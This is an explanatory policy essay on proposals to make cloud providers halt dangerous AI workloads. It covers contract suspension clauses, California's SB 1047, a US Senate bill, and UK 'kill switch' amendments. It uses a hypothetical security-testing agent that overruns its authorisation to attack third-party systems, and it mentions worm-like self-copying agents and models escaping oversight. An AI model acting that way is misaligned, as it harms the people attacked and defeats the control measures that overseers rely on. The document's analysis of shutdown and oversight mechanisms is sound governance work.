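# Should cloud providers have a legal duty to halt customers' dangerous AI workloads?

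## What cloud providers control and what a duty to halt could require

Cloud providers are companies that rent out computers over the internet. Customers choose machines from a menu, pay for them by the second, hour or month, and usually never see the data centres that house the machines. AI developers use these services heavily because AI work needs large numbers of accelerators, specialised chips that are expensive to buy, power and cool. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of providers as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would need tens of thousands of top-end accelerators working for 90 days.

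Cloud providers run the machines that their customers use, so they can also stop them. Some proposals in AI policy would therefore legally require providers to halt a customer's AI workload when it is dangerous. A workload is a computing job or a set of related jobs, and halting it can mean slowing it down, suspending it or ending it permanently. Some supporters of a duty would let the provider decide when to halt a workload, while others want providers to act only on a government's order. Opponents would leave the duty with the companies that build and run AI models, and would require providers only to check who their customers are.

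### The layers beneath a rented job

A small security testing company might use an AI agent, a program in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, to probe its clients' software for security flaws. The agent would run on rented machines, and several businesses may be involved between the agent and its electricity supply.

The data centre's landlord, at the lowest level, supplies the building, power and cooling, and often owns none of the computers inside. The landlord can cut the power to a room or a row of cabinets, which stops every job running there, whoever it belongs to. At the next level, some providers rent out whole physical computers, on which customers install their own software. Such a provider can switch off or disconnect a customer's computer, which stops everything the customer runs on it but leaves other customers' machines working.

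An ordinary cloud service divides its hardware into virtual machines, which are computers created in software, and several can share one physical machine. The provider can stop a single virtual machine, cut its network connection, or close the customer's whole account. On a managed platform, customers send requests to a developer's finished model, which the cloud provider hosts, instead of renting a machine. The provider can refuse one customer's requests to one model while leaving that customer's website and databases running.

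The security company might also have bought its computing from a reseller, a firm that buys from a large provider and resells to its own customers. The reseller can close its customer's account, but the large provider may have to act through the reseller's account. One sample clause in *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses*, from the contract library Law Insider, lets AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suspend the reseller's accounts through which the customer gets access. AWS then notifies the reseller, which is solely responsible for telling the customer. If several customers share one of those accounts, suspending it cuts off all of them.

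Cloud providers can close a customer's whole account more easily than they can cut off a single model. Heim and colleagues rated closing an account "highly feasible" and noted that providers do it widely. They thought that in 2024 a provider could not cut off a particular model, or one that had begun to behave dangerously, without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider that knows which virtual machine is causing trouble can still stop it, or reduce its computing power during an investigation, but may not know what else the machine was doing.

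Even a company closer to the users cannot always cut off only the users it is told to. According to a law-firm article that Mondaq published in mid-2026, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not tell American users from others, so it disabled the models for everybody.

Sometimes an AI developer has no separate cloud provider that could halt its workloads. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that some leading AI firms ran their own data centres, and gave Meta as an example of a company that supplies computing power mainly to itself. Google develops models and also rents out machines. Heim and colleagues want any rules to cover such internal supply, so that a company cannot escape them by not calling itself a customer. Even then, a duty to halt would require these companies to stop their own workloads,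 with no independent provider to do it for them.

A law would also have to state whether the duty covers ready-made model services as well as rented machines, because a provider can halt use much more selectively on a model service. Heim and colleagues leave these services out of their definition of a compute provider, but the large cloud companies sell both.

### What a halt interrupts

To train a model, the developer's software repeatedly feeds it data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for weeks or months. Hardware often fails during such a long job, so developers periodically save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters and the state of the run. After a halt, they can resume from the last checkpoint, but they lose the work done since it was saved and the time the machines stood idle.

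Checkpoints make a mistaken halt of a training run fairly easy to correct, but they also limit what a justified halt achieves. A customer that holds a copy of the checkpoint can resume with another provider, if it can find enough machines there. To prevent that, the first provider would have to lock the stored files as well as stop the processors, and it still could not reach copies held elsewhere. In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) promises departing customers 30 days to retrieve their data, except when it has ended the contract for cause.

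Inference, the running of a finished model to answer questions or drive an agent, can't be paused in the same way, because users' requests fail as soon as the machines stop. The Mondaq article describes a hypothetical accountancy practice whose AI agent takes on new clients, enters their details and runs the compliance checks. The practice might tolerate a few days' interruption, but weeks or months could be disastrous. If a cloud provider wrongly halted a harmless inference workload, most of the people hurt would have no contract with the provider and no warning.

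When harm is already under way, though, a halt does the most good against inference. Cutting off an agent that is attacking someone immediately stops the attack from those machines. A training run rarely harms anyone while it is running, so the reason to halt it is a forecast of what the finished model would do or enable. The provider, or whoever instructs it, therefore has more time to decide whether to halt training, but less evidence to base the decision on.

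### Suspension as a right in standard contracts

Cloud providers' standard terms already include a broadly worded power to halt customers, so providers do not need a new law to permit it. The table compares the clauses most relevant to an attack on outside systems in the AWS agreement (updated June 2026), the Google Cloud terms (as of April 2026) and the Microsoft terms (as of August 2026).

| Provider | Ground for suspension | Warning to the customer | Extent |
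|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Use that poses a security risk to AWS's services or to any third party | None in advance: suspension may take effect as soon as AWS gives notice | Any portion or all of the services, for the customer or for one of its users |
| Google Cloud | Breach of the acceptable use policy | 24 hours to correct the breach, with exceptions | All or part of the services, until the customer corrects the breach |
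| Microsoft | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to, or disrupt, any service, device, account or network | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act at once | Only as far as reasonably necessary |

Google does not always have to wait 24 hours before suspending a customer. A separate clause lets it suspend immediately when a customer breaks any of a list of restrictions, one of which is breaching the acceptable use policy. A Google support page also warns that a violation that creates an emergency security issue may lead to suspension without notice. The terms have changed since April. By October 2026, Google had extended its use restrictions to AI agents by name, according to ConductAtlas, a third-party site that tracks changes in online contracts.

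During a suspension, the customer still owes whatever fees AWS chooses to bill. AWS can also end any customer's contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, or immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A request need not be legally binding, so the contract already lets AWS cut off a customer because an official asked.

Under all of these clauses, the provider "may" suspend a customer but does not have to. The clauses protect the provider against its customer, who has agreed in advance to the possibility of suspension, though whether a given suspension would hold up in court is a separate question. They promise nothing to a hospital or bank that is attacked. In an Azure agreement, Microsoft states that it "does not and will not assume any obligations" regarding its customers' data or their use of the product. Under the AWS agreement, a customer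 that learns one of its own users has broken the rules "will immediately suspend" that user, but AWS does not accept the same duty for itself.

### Four duties, one attack

A statute could turn this freedom into an obligation in at least four ways. Suppose the security company's agent is sent to test a client's software, but then starts using the rented machines to break into systems whose owners never agreed to a test.

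Under a capability duty, the provider must be technically able to halt the workload. The clearest model is California's 2024 bill *SB 1047*, which would have required operators of computing clusters to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" of the resources a customer was using to train or operate models, with a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation. The bill is defunct, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, its entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation. It would have done little in the example, because the requirement applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train one of the very large models the bill covered, and a small security company rents far less. Even with a lower threshold, the provider would have had to be able to shut the workload down but would have had no obligation to do so.

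An order duty obliges the provider to halt a workload when a public authority directs it to, so the provider need not judge the customer itself. Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow regulations giving a minister power to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in "an AI security or operational emergency". Before a provider had to halt the runaway agent, a victim would have to report the attack, and officials would have to trace it to the provider, satisfy the legal test and issue the direction. A handful of break-ins would probably not meet that test, because according to Mondaq the power is meant for technology that is likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. A lower threshold would cover the agent, but these steps would still take time, and an automated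 attack can do a lot of damage in an afternoon.

A notice duty starts only when the provider has specific knowledge or a credible warning of danger. For example, one of the victims might send the provider logs showing the times of the intrusions and the network addresses they came from. The provider would then have to check the complaint and, if it is valid, stop the machines. The industry already follows this pattern for copyright. Google Cloud responds to notices of alleged infringement and closes the accounts of repeat infringers, because US law gives it a safe harbour from liability if it does. The hard part is deciding what makes a warning credible, since a competitor of the security company could send a false one.

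The most demanding version is a monitoring duty, which would require the provider to look for dangerous workloads and halt them on its own judgment, even if no victim has complained. In the example, the provider would have to notice the intrusions in its own data and realise that they were unauthorised. That would be difficult because this customer's ordinary business is breaking into systems with permission, and a consented test and a crime can look the same from outside. A provider that waits for certainty risks a missed halt, the failure to stop a dangerous workload, and would then be in breach of the law, but one that acts on suspicion may shut down a legitimate company in the middle of its work. Whether such a duty is workable depends on how much the provider could learn without reading the customer's data.

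An order duty tends to bring a capability duty with it, because an order achieves nothing if the provider can't carry it out. But neither an order duty nor a notice duty requires the provider to watch its customers. Heim and colleagues similarly insist on separating the checking of customers from action against them, since a provider can cut off access based on intelligence from law enforcement without having detected anything itself.

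### What "dangerous" could mean

The word "dangerous" has at least three meanings in these debates, and each covers different workloads. One is illegal use. The agent's intrusions are crimes in most countries whether or not AI is involved, and providers have experience with similar cases. Google Cloud, for example, lists malware and phishing among the abuses its staff act against. To apply this meaning, a provider has to know the facts, including who consented to what, but it does not need a theory of AI risk.

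In a second sense, a workload is dangerous if it breaks a rule written for AI. A developer might train a model above a size threshold without telling the government, or run one without a required licence. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold machines until the developer proves that it has notified the authorities. This is closer to checking paperwork than to judging danger, because whether a developer has followed the rules doesn't show how harmful its model is.

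The third is the risk of catastrophic harm. Computer Weekly reports that the British amendment is aimed at AI systems that pose a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. In *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, ControlAI, the campaign group that worked on the amendment with Sobel, highlights its definition of superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". That definition concerns what a system could do, even if it has not done anything yet. A provider cannot tell from billing records or a victim's complaint whether a system meets it, and would need evidence from tests of the model itself, which the developer is more likely to hold. The security company's agent would probably not meet the definition despite the trouble it is causing, while a training run that has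 broken no law and triggered no complaint might be producing a model that does.

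## The case for a duty on the provider itself

An AI developer can usually stop its own model, and in most cases nobody else needs to. Supporters of a duty on cloud providers are concerned with cases where the developer does not want to stop, notices the problem too late, or has lost control of the model. The cloud provider may then be the only business that can still end the job, and supporters think the law should not leave that decision to the provider's goodwill.

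The strongest version of this position requires a cloud provider to know who is renting very large amounts of computing power, to maintain the ability to cut those customers off, and to cut a customer off when they meet a condition that lawmakers have set in advance. The provider would not have to work out which models could cause a catastrophe. This goes further than a duty to obey official orders, because the provider would act without waiting for one.

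### What the four roles ask of a provider

Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers with other companies that governments already rely on to enforce rules. Airlines check passengers' identities and stop some of them from boarding. Banks verify their customers, keep records and act against illicit payments. Cloud providers already have some similar duties, such as reporting child sexual abuse material. For the most capable AI models, Heim and colleagues would also have cloud providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

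A securer protects models from theft. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that a careful provider and a careful customer could together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. A record keeper keeps information on customers and the machines they use, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to a real company after an incident. A verifier checks what customers claim. For example, a developer might say it is training several small models rather than one large model that it would have to report, and the provider would check this against its usage data.

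As an enforcer, a cloud provider restricts or cuts off a customer's computing power. It could withhold machines until a developer has notified the government, deny them to a developer whose licence a regulator has refused, automatically block an unapproved model, or slow a workload until approval arrives. Heim and colleagues name three situations in which stopping a job might be desirable: the developer has used more computing power than its approval permits, a deployed model is actively causing harm, or the developer is on the Entity List, a US government list of organisations subject to export restrictions.

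Most of these grounds leave the provider little to judge. A regulator decides who needs a licence and who goes on the list, and the provider only has to establish a fact about its customer. Active harm is different, because somebody must decide whether harm is occurring and whether the workload is causing it. Heim and colleagues also suggest that a provider might limit a workload that raises "red flags" while it investigates, which requires some judgment too. They give the provider the most freedom over its terms of service, where it could add AI safety rules and enforce them as it sees fit. But they describe that as self-regulation, so the provider would have no duty to do it.

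The compulsory part of the enforcer role therefore depends mainly on a regulator's rules. Heim and colleagues write that before providers could fill this role, the US government would need new legal powers, formal rules on who may use computing power at a given scale, channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of authority. They also want customers to be able to appeal. A monitoring duty would go well beyond their proposal.

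This makes the role easier to defend, because a company that rents out machines has no special skill in forecasting what a model will do. But providers have nothing to check customers against until a government writes the rules. Heim and colleagues built their American case study on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 AI order, which required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so American providers can no longer use it to check their customers.

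### A customer check that ends in a cut-off

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), an earlier proposal, contains a more definite duty to halt. It adapts the identity checks banks use to prevent money laundering. The scheme would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which Egan and Heim suggest setting at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so the scheme would initially have covered only a handful of models.

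A provider can calculate a customer's total operations from its bills, because it charges for chips by the hour and knows roughly how many operations each chip performs. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common estimate for training GPT-4, and a customer rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve a third of that. The customer would reach the threshold after about 70 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80%, which would come after about 35 and 56 days.

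Before the customer reaches the threshold, the provider would have to verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). It would also ask in general terms what the customer wants the machines for, and report customers that match the government's high-risk profiles. If the customer reaches the threshold before the check is complete, Egan and Heim would have the provider end the customer's access.

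That cut-off is a duty to halt that applies without a government order or any judgment about the model. It would probably surprise few customers. Egan and Heim expect most customers to stay far below the threshold or to go far above it from the start, and a purchase worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team first. They would also let the government direct a provider to pause or end service to anyone who violates the scheme, so their proposal combines an automatic halt with a duty to obey government orders.

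The history of bank reporting rules shows two problems that such a duty could face. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then caused a sharp rise in reports. Customers responded by splitting large cash transactions into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to prevent this, although US competition law may restrict such sharing.

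Their scheme covers the development of models but not inference, so it would not affect the security company's runaway agent, which runs a finished model on a modest number of machines.

In *Governing AI* (2023), Microsoft, itself a large cloud provider, proposed that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems and city traffic, should run only in licensed data centres. This would cover some inference workloads. The system's developer would build in a "safety brake", a way to disengage the system if it behaved in unintended ways. To get a licence, the data centre's operator would have to provide a second, separate way to intervene in case the first brake failed. The operator need not be a cloud company, since a power utility could qualify for a licence with its own machines.

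Microsoft compares the data centre's brake to the one that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854, which caught a lift after he had cut its cable. Unlike a stopped lift, a stopped grid controller is safe only if people or simpler equipment can take over at once. Microsoft's four steps for these systems also do not specify any event that would oblige the data centre to apply its brake, so they amount to a duty to be able to halt a narrow class of workloads.

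The same document supports customer checks, but would assign them to whichever company deals directly with the customer in sensitive uses. That could be the cloud provider, the model's developer or the maker of an application. The cloud provider might therefore never check a customer that sends requests to a developer's hosted model.

### Whether the premises hold

All these proposals assume that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, needs a great deal of computing power. For training, the evidence is good. Egan and Heim cite research showing that the computing power used in training had grown 55-million-fold since 2010. But they acknowledge that some less advanced models, which don't need a huge cluster, already raise concerns about biochemical weapons or assist targeted cyberattacks. Better algorithms also let developers achieve the same result with fewer operations,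 so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the intended models over time. Microsoft observed that running a finished model, known as inference, takes less specialised equipment than training it. The assumption is therefore weakest for inference, where halting a workload can do the most immediate good.

Because the supply of computing power is concentrated, a regulator could supervise a few providers instead of every developer. Egan and Heim estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are large enough for a major training run, that leading US technology companies own most of them, and that only a minority hold AI chips. But supply is less concentrated than this argument needs. Several of the largest providers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are Chinese, and a US statute would have little power over them. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave and Lambda also rent out AI chips. Customers who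 dislike one provider's rules may go to another, and how many would do so affects how much any national duty can achieve.

The strongest of the four claims is that a provider can physically stop a job. Egan and Heim write that a government cannot retrieve an exported chip or control how the buyer uses it, while a provider can shut off rented access at any time. Shutting off access ends the job on the provider's machines but does not necessarily end the project.

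The last premise is that developers will sometimes fail to stop by themselves. Heim and colleagues point out that governments depend heavily on what AI companies report about their own work, and that these companies have growing reasons to obscure it. This argument rests on incentives, not on any cases of developers refusing to stop. Anthropic's response to the US suspension order is evidence against this premise, since the company cut off more users than the government had asked.

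A developer's inability to stop a model is a better reason for a duty on the provider than its unwillingness to do so. A developer cannot shut down a copy that thieves run on rented machines, or one that someone else runs there after downloading parameters the developer published. The provider renting out the machines can stop such a copy whether or not it has any connection with the original developer. In 2023 Microsoft could answer worries about models evading control by citing outside tests, which found that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude lacked the necessary abilities. Those models are now several generations old, so the tests are little evidence of whether a developer could always stop a current one.

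### When the law should enlist a gatekeeper

A 1986 article by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman offers a way to judge whether these facts justify a duty. It examines when the law should hold a third party liable for failing to prevent someone else's wrongdoing. Kraakman's "gatekeepers" are private parties who can block wrongdoing by withholding cooperation the wrongdoer needs, such as a pharmacist who refuses a forged prescription.

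Kraakman set four conditions for gatekeeper liability to succeed:

- Practicable penalties against the wrongdoers fail to deter serious misconduct.
- Private incentives for the gatekeeper to step in are missing or inadequate.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the market offers the wrongdoer.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

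Deterrence fails for some cloud customers. A criminal group that rents machines through a shell company may never face a court. A small developer could cause far more damage than it could pay for, and once a fine is large enough to bankrupt it, increasing the fine adds no deterrence. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of an AI agent that behaves like a computer worm, acquiring extra machines to copy itself. Penalties cannot deter a program directly, and its owner may not know what it is doing.

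An established AI company is much easier to deter than a shell company or small developer, because it has assets, a reputation and executives whom a court can reach. Thresholds based on computing power select customers able to spend tens of millions of dollars, so they mostly capture those that ordinary penalties deter best and often miss shell companies and small developers. Supporters of a duty can rightly reply that a catastrophe would exceed even a large company's ability to pay, but this justifies a duty only for the most extreme harms.

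Providers' private incentives are also inadequate. Providers want to protect their networks and reputations, so they have good reason to remove a customer whose attacks disrupt their service. They have less reason to stop a profitable training run whose finished model might hurt strangers a year later, and their contracts do not oblige them to.

Financial ties between providers and AI developers weaken the incentive further. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon, and warn that both parties in such a relationship profit from rapid progress and may collude on false reports. Microsoft has described a supercomputer in Iowa that it built exclusively for OpenAI, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. These ties strengthen the argument for a legal duty, since goodwill will not be enough, but they also make the provider a less trustworthy gatekeeper.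 Heim and colleagues would therefore regulate the providers too, through spot checks, whistleblower schemes, possible licences, and rules to keep them sufficiently independent of their customers.

Kraakman's other two conditions depend on whether the provider can recognise misconduct at a tolerable cost and whether a customer it cuts off can quickly rent equivalent machines elsewhere. If either condition fails, liability will impose costs without preventing much harm.

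### California's attempt

The most developed legal text is section 22604 of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024). It applied to any person operating a "computing cluster", which the bill defined as a set of machines that can train AI, is linked by a data-centre network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and has a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

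An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second with the 16-bit numbers commonly used in training, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s. But the bill did not specify the type of number. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and its advertised speed doubles again for data with a suitable pattern of zeros, so 25,000 chips would have been enough on the widest reading of "theoretical maximum". Newer chips are faster, so fewer would have been needed over time.

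On the 16-bit reading, the definition left out some clusters large enough to train a covered model. The bill's "covered models" were initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, plus some expensive modifications of them. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at a third of its peak speed could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 70 days, yet it would have only half the capacity needed to make its owner an operator under the bill. Heim and colleagues noticed the same gap in Executive Order 14110, which used the same figures for capacity and network speed.

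The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. It then had to:

- identify the customer and record its contact details, its means and source of payment, and its business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat these checks before each later use on that scale
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer managed the machines, with the time of each access
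- hold records of its compliance for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
- be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using for AI models.

An AI company that trained models on its own cluster had no customer to check. The bill covered such a company separately as a developer and also required it to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

The two shutdown requirements differed in how they treated stolen models. A developer had to be able to stop training a covered model and to stop running the covered models and derivatives it controlled, but not copies that had left its control. The cloud section applied to "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". That wording includes inference as well as training, regardless of who built the model, so it would have reached a thief who rented enough machines.

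Section 22604 did not specify when an operator had to use this capability. The bill required developers, but not cloud providers, to describe in detail the conditions under which they would shut a model down. Developers also had to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The Attorney General could have sued an operator that lacked the capability, but failing to use it would not have violated section 22604, even if the operator knew that a customer was causing harm.

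The bill's penalties specific to cluster operators were small compared with the business at stake. They were capped at $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. A covered training run cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, so the first penalty could not have exceeded 0.05% of the customer's spending. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, a cap of at least $10 million for a newly trained covered model. The Bank of Boston case suggests that the prospect of enforcement can change behaviour even when the fine is modest, but $50,000 would hardly have outweighed the loss of a major customer.

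Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by cost and scale, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He did not object separately to the cloud provisions, but his complaint about scale applies to them too, because only very large customers triggered the operator's duties.

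In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It kept SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but dropped all of section 22604. California law now regulates frontier developers but does not require cloud providers to check those customers or to be able to shut them down.

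### The federal alternative

A group of US senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) in December 2024. It would have given cloud providers a smaller role than California's bill but threatened them with larger fines. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

| Duty or penalty | California Legislature, SB 1047 | U.S. Senate, S. 5616 |
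|---|---|---|
| Customers to check | Any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model | Foreign customers only |
| Main information | Identity, payment, contact details, purpose and access records | Name, internet address, place of use and beneficial owners |
| Reporting | Records to the Attorney General on request | Customers or transactions that could pose national security risks |
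| Halting | Capability to shut down the customer's AI resources | No duty |
| Maximum fine for a provider | $50,000 for a first violation, then $100,000, up to $10 million for related violations | $1 million a day |

S. 5616 would have given a new office in the Department of Commerce the power to stop a dangerous model. Developers would have had to test their largest models and submit the results before release. The office could then have taken up to 90 days to review a model, and could have prohibited its deployment if its chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks were not sufficiently controlled. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

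The U.S. Senate bill defined deployment as a developer giving others access to a model outside the developer's custody. Its prohibition on deployment therefore applied to the developer, and the cloud provider had no obligation to enforce it. The prohibition also applied late, because a developer could still finish training the model and use it internally.

Neither bill required a provider to halt a workload because it was dangerous. To create that duty, a legislature would have to add a trigger to a text like section 22604. A provider could apply the automatic cut-off that Egan and Heim propose from its own records, but the cut-off would stop only customers who had not passed the identity check. A company that could document its identity would pass the check and keep its machines even if it was training a dangerous model.

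## The case for halting only on a government order

A company that can prove its identity will pass a customer check even if it is running a dangerous workload, so someone still has to decide when to halt the workload. Some reformers would give that decision to a public authority and have the cloud provider carry it out. The provider would have to obey halt orders (an order duty) and maintain the ability to carry them out (a capability duty). It would also keep its existing contractual right to suspend customers.

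British parliamentarians proposed two versions of this idea in 2026 as amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and their suppliers. An American bill from that summer would use a similar order but direct it to the company that operates the model.

### What officials know and answer for

Officials can see incidents across many victims, while a cloud provider sees only its own customers and the complaints that reach it. The chair of a parliamentary security committee told the Commons on 16 June 2026 that the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber agency, deals with about four nationally significant incidents a week (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

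Suppose the security company's runaway agent has broken into a hospital, a water company and a port. Each victim knows only about its own intrusion, and the provider might receive a single complaint that looks like a dispute over what a security test was allowed to cover. An agency with all three reports can match the network addresses and trace them to one customer. It may also know from secret intelligence that the customer is a front for a foreign state, and it could order a halt without telling the provider why.

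This advantage exists only if the reports reach the right office in time. An amendment debated on the same day would have required the national incident response team to send technical details to the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, within 72 hours of learning about an incident that materially involved machine learning. The amendment never came to a vote, and its 72-hour deadline would have been slow for an automated attack.

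Supporters also argue that whoever decides on a shutdown should be democratically accountable. A shutdown can interrupt one public service to protect another, since a data centre being used to attack the electricity grid may also hold hospital records. Parliament can question a minister who makes that choice, and can help to remove one who makes it badly. Without a duty to halt on a government order, the choice would fall to a few companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, told MPs that AWS and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, citing an estimate by the competition regulator. Both companies are American, and British voters have no say over either.

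An order would also spare the provider a judgment it is badly placed to make. The provider would have to confirm that the order is genuine and find the right machines, but it would not have to decide whether a break-in was a test the target had agreed to or whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A provider that had invested in a developer would no longer be judging its own business partner. But the judgment would be no easier for officials, who would usually know less than the provider about what runs on which machine, so they would still depend on the provider's records and the developer's tests.

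### Sobel's clause in the Commons

Alex Sobel proposed the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. The amendment would only have allowed the government to create a shutdown power later, by regulations.

The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things. First, a network or information system of the kind the bill protects has suffered a security or operational compromise. Second, an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not the AI system was acting autonomously. Third, the compromise is reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe,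 large-scale harm to human life.

The definition of superintelligence that ControlAI highlights is not part of this test. It appears in a list of subjects that ministers would have to cover in six-monthly reports to Parliament. The test requires that something has already gone wrong, so the minister would have to forecast how much worse it could get, rather than what a model might one day do.

The words "used or deployed" set a less obvious limit. The clause defines them as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to those who run essential services. A model still in training is available only to its developer, and a stolen model that a criminal group keeps on rented machines is available only to that group. On a literal reading, neither could trigger the power, even if it were attacking the electricity grid.

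Data-centre operators, by contrast, would have duties long before any emergency. For data centres used to train, deploy or run AI, the regulations would have to cover:

- the technical equipment needed to carry out a shutdown
- secure channels through which the minister could send a direction
- regular emergency exercises, to check that the operator can receive a direction safely and carry it out
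- the steps an operator must complete before it may restart, including an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence.

The exercises may be the most useful item on the list. An operator that has never practiced shutting down one customer's cluster may not discover until a real attack that the cluster shares storage or cooling with a hospital's systems.

Breaking these rules would be an offence, although Sobel's text sets no penalty. The restart rules contain no deadline for officials to approve a restart and no quicker route for an operator that received a mistaken order, so an operator that had done nothing wrong would still need to complete the review. The regulations could add both, but the clause does not require them to.

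Sobel's clause protects an operator only when officials step in because they reasonably believe the operator is breaking the preparation rules or is about to. The regulations could then let officials close the premises or turn systems off, but the clause provides for written notice with reasons and for an application to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. An operator that receives an ordinary shutdown direction gets neither protection, though it could presumably still seek judicial review, the general procedure for challenging a minister's decision. Customers whose work stops have no right to apply to the court in either case.

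Within seven days of directing a shutdown, the minister would have to lay a report before Parliament giving the reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The direction could continue without either House's approval.

### Clement-Jones's version in the Lords

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, revived the clause with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. The text in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 26 August, partly closes the gap in Sobel's trigger. Under this text, an emergency could arise from any AI system "operating from data centres", including a criminal group's private model.

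The shutdown power did not change to match. A minister could shut down a data centre or an AI system deployed on a substantial scale. A private model is not deployed on that scale, so the minister's only explicit option would be to shut down the data centre where it runs, along with every other customer's work there. An official could ask the cloud provider to stop only that customer, and the standard contracts would allow the provider to do so, but the clause would not require it.

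Clement-Jones also extended the duties to "AI providers", meaning those who deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. Like data-centre operators, they would have to install shutdown equipment and rehearse its use. Anyone who broke the preparation rules could face up to two years in prison, a fine, or both.

The new penalty paragraph changed the numbering of the paragraphs after it, and the drafters did not update the cross-references. As printed in August, the duty to give notice applies to powers exercised under the penalty paragraph, which contains no such powers. The provision on the High Court has the same fault. These errors would be easy to correct, but in that version the operator's right to challenge an intervention depended on a reference to the wrong paragraph.

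A separate amendment from Clement-Jones would have let the AI Security Institute set standards for certain frontier systems, inspect them, and require a provider or operator to suspend any that fell short. It set a lower threshold, a material risk to the systems behind essential activities, and would have required the government to make rules on notice, representations and appeals. Those rules suit a slower danger, such as a model that fails a safety test, because there is time to hear the company first.

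### The government's answer

Sobel's clause never came to a vote. MPs voted on three amendments, none of them about shutting down AI, according to Valerie Vaz MP's account of the 16 June debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). According to Hansard (2026), the official record, Onwurah acknowledged minister Kanishka Narayan's argument for avoiding technology-specific regulation where possible, and Narayan agreed to work with her committee on technology-specific risks. The Commons passed the bill that day.

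The Lords committee stage opened on 1 September. By 4 September, peers had UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), which began at clause 37, after the point where Clement-Jones wanted to insert his clause.

The government publicly rejected the idea later that month. In LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. The spokesperson also said that the companies developing AI products are responsible for making them safe. Officials added that the government was considering further targeted measures, which would have to be proportionate.

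The point about other countries is correct, since a British order could not stop a model running in Virginia, and shutting a data centre near London would not delete copies held abroad. But shutting that data centre could still end an attack coming from it. The government's objection is therefore strong against a kill switch meant to stop superintelligence, the threat that ControlAI emphasises, but much weaker against one meant to stop a dangerous system on British machines.

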